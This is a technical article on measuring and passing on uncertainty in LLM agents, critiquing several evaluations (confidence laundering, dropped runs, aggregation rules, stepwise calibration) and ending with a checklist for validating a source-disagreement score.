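An agent's output often goes to another program. If the agent passes on only its answer, that program can't distinguish a firm choice from a narrow one. For example, an agent might choose the search "Harwick ferry" with a probability of 95%, or with 36% when two alternatives have 34% and 30%. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, but the search tool receives the same query in both. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "confidence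 laundering" for cases where a shaky decision looks reliable because it arrives as a tidy query or answer.

In one experiment, Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered HotpotQA questions with a web search tool. It ran 20 times per question, and each question was labelled certain or uncertain from the semantic entropy of the answers. A second component then had to recover this label from what the agent passed on.

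| What the agent passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

These figures measure whether the recipient could recover the first agent's uncertainty, not whether it could detect wrong answers. The accuracy column is also less impressive than it looks. About 79% of questions counted as uncertain in the set of 600 for which Shi and colleagues report that share. If the test had the same balance, always guessing "uncertain" would have been as accurate as using the written description.

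Shi and colleagues argue that a single number loses too much information, and that agents should pass on something derived from their activations. However, their label is based on the semantic entropy, so passing on the entropy would have recovered the label almost perfectly. The numerical score in the test must have been less informative than the entropy. Someone who has already run an agent 20 times can send the next program the count of each answer and the sources behind it, without needing the agent's activations.

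### How evaluations mislead

Correctly calculated evaluations of an uncertainty score can still mislead. AUROC, for instance, was the same for the clinical database and the news questions, although their error rates were very different. The error rate at the chosen threshold matters more to a user than AUROC does.

Leaving out unfinished runs changes the sample. Suppose 60 of 100 runs end with a right answer, 20 end with a wrong one, and 20 crash or run out of steps. Dropping the unfinished runs raises the success rate from 60% to 75%. The AUROC may rise or fall. It may fall if the unfinished runs disagreed widely, because dropping them removes failures with high uncertainty scores. It may rise if they all got stuck in the same way, because those failures had low uncertainty scores.

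Missing runs can be hard to notice in published results. Matsnev planned 100 tasks for each method on each benchmark, but DeepSeek-v3.2's reported rates on the household tasks with unclear requests are consistent with 63 tasks for the single confidence score, 84 for the version that the agent could reread, and 83 for the two separate scores. The reason for the gaps is unclear, but the methods may not have been tested on the same tasks.

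A test with few failures gives only a rough estimate of how well a score detects them. If a score has an AUROC of 0.75 on 100 tasks, the 95% interval extends about 0.1 on either side when half of the tasks are failures, but about 0.2 when only five are. Strong agents fail less often, so testing a score on them takes more tasks.

Errors in matching answers can mark right answers as failures, as when Mehta's scoring rejected "Pasek and Paul". Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.85, and half of the supposed failures are right answers that the grader rejected. If their scores resemble those of other right answers, the AUROC for that half is 0.5, and the measured AUROC falls to the average, 0.675. Matching errors can also raise the measured AUROC. When an agent words the same answer differently across runs, a crude comparison may count the different wordings as disagreement and also mark them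 as wrong, so disagreement appears to predict failure.

The rule for combining a run's action confidences into one score can matter more than the uncertainty method. Matsnev tested four rules. For GPT-5.1 on the standard household tasks, with one confidence score per step, the AUROC was 0.65 for the average, 0.71 for the minimum, 0.85 for the last step and 0.91 for the product. With the product, the AUROC ranged only from 0.90 to 0.96 across uncertainty methods.

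The product of the confidences did well mainly because failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result. When Matsnev replaced every confidence with a random number, the product still had an AUROC of 0.92. Using 1 divided by the number of steps as the score gave an AUROC of 0.96.

The paper defines the product with a correction for length, the geometric mean, but the results suggest that the calculation left it out. A long run of random numbers would score about 0.37 with the correction and close to zero without it. Scores close to zero would make the calibration error close to the success rate, and the paper reports an error of 0.565 and a success rate of 57.5%.

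### Testing confidence during a run

A warning is useful only if it comes before the agent acts, so Lin and colleagues test the estimate of overall success at several points in each run.

Confidence in each step isn't enough to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a task, because the steps can depend on each other. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent is correctly 50% confident in each. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of finishing. But if both steps depend on the same guess, they succeed together half of the time, and if one succeeds only when the other fails, the agent never finishes. In household tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them would be right, while the actual share was 62%.

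The proposed measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, works like ordinary calibration error but includes an estimate from every chosen point in every run. The protocol around it has several parts:

- Report calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).
- Compare the estimate with a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. The final length isn't a fair baseline, because nobody knows it while the agent is working.
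- Give the average gap between stated and actual success at each step, with its sign, so that early and late errors can't cancel out.
- Calculate intervals by resampling whole runs, since all the estimates from one run share an outcome, and refit any calibration map each time.
- Let the runs continue during the test even where the estimate would have stopped them.

Lin and colleagues applied this to a ReAct agent with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions. The agent stated its chance of success at each of 954 steps. It succeeded on 65.7% of the questions, with 12 unfinished runs counted as failures.

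| Estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated chance after an isotonic map | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of the step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Position in the run and final length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

A step counter was better calibrated than the agent's own estimate and only slightly worse at ranking. After a correction for multiple tests, neither difference was statistically significant. The last row shows how much evaluation results can improve with information that a live system wouldn't have.

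The stated chance of success also drifted from too low to too high as runs went on, which the overall calibration error doesn't show. It was 17 percentage points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. The isotonic map reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. Some of this drift would occur even if the agent gave the same number at every step, because successful runs tend to finish early and most of the runs left are failures. An operator still needs the estimate to fall at those later steps.

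A stronger model didn't fix the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the same questions correctly, but its calibration error was 0.248, twice as high. It was overconfident at every step, though its estimates ranked the runs better than the step counter, whose AUROC was only 0.495.

On the household tasks, which allowed up to 50 steps, the step counter instead beat Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success on all three measures. The model's estimate was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. In the runs where the model made a mistake, its average confidence in the first mistaken action was 86%, but only 10% of those runs succeeded.

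Lin and colleagues measured stated confidence from single runs and left out methods that sample several paths, so their results don't show how well disagreement between runs would have done. The same protocol would work for testing it.

### Checks for source disagreement

Before relying on u_ret or a similar score, a user should carry out these checks on their own tasks:

1. Collect tasks with known answers from each domain where the agent will work. Keep the number of runs, the temperature and the definition of a source the same as in real use, and count unfinished runs as failures.
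2. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong, starting with those on which all the runs agreed. Correct any matching errors before calculating anything else.
3. Look at the tasks with the highest scores. If the runs mostly chose between copies of the same evidence, merge the copies and recalculate.
4. Compare the score with the number of steps, answer agreement and the agent's stated confidence. Then predict failure from these three alone and again with source disagreement added. If the second prediction is no better on new tasks, the extra calculation isn't worthwhile.
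5. Choose the threshold on one half of the tasks and measure coverage and the error rate on the other half, separately for each domain. Even if the agent answers 60 test tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 5%.
6. Hide an important source from the agent on some tasks and plant a false one on others. Count how often the runs then agree on a wrong answer, since the threshold won't catch those cases.
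7. Try the planned response on the tasks with high scores. Record how often another search, a question to the user or a human reviewer corrects the result, and how often it spoils a right answer.
8. Repeat the checks after any change to the model, the tools, the instructions or the search index.
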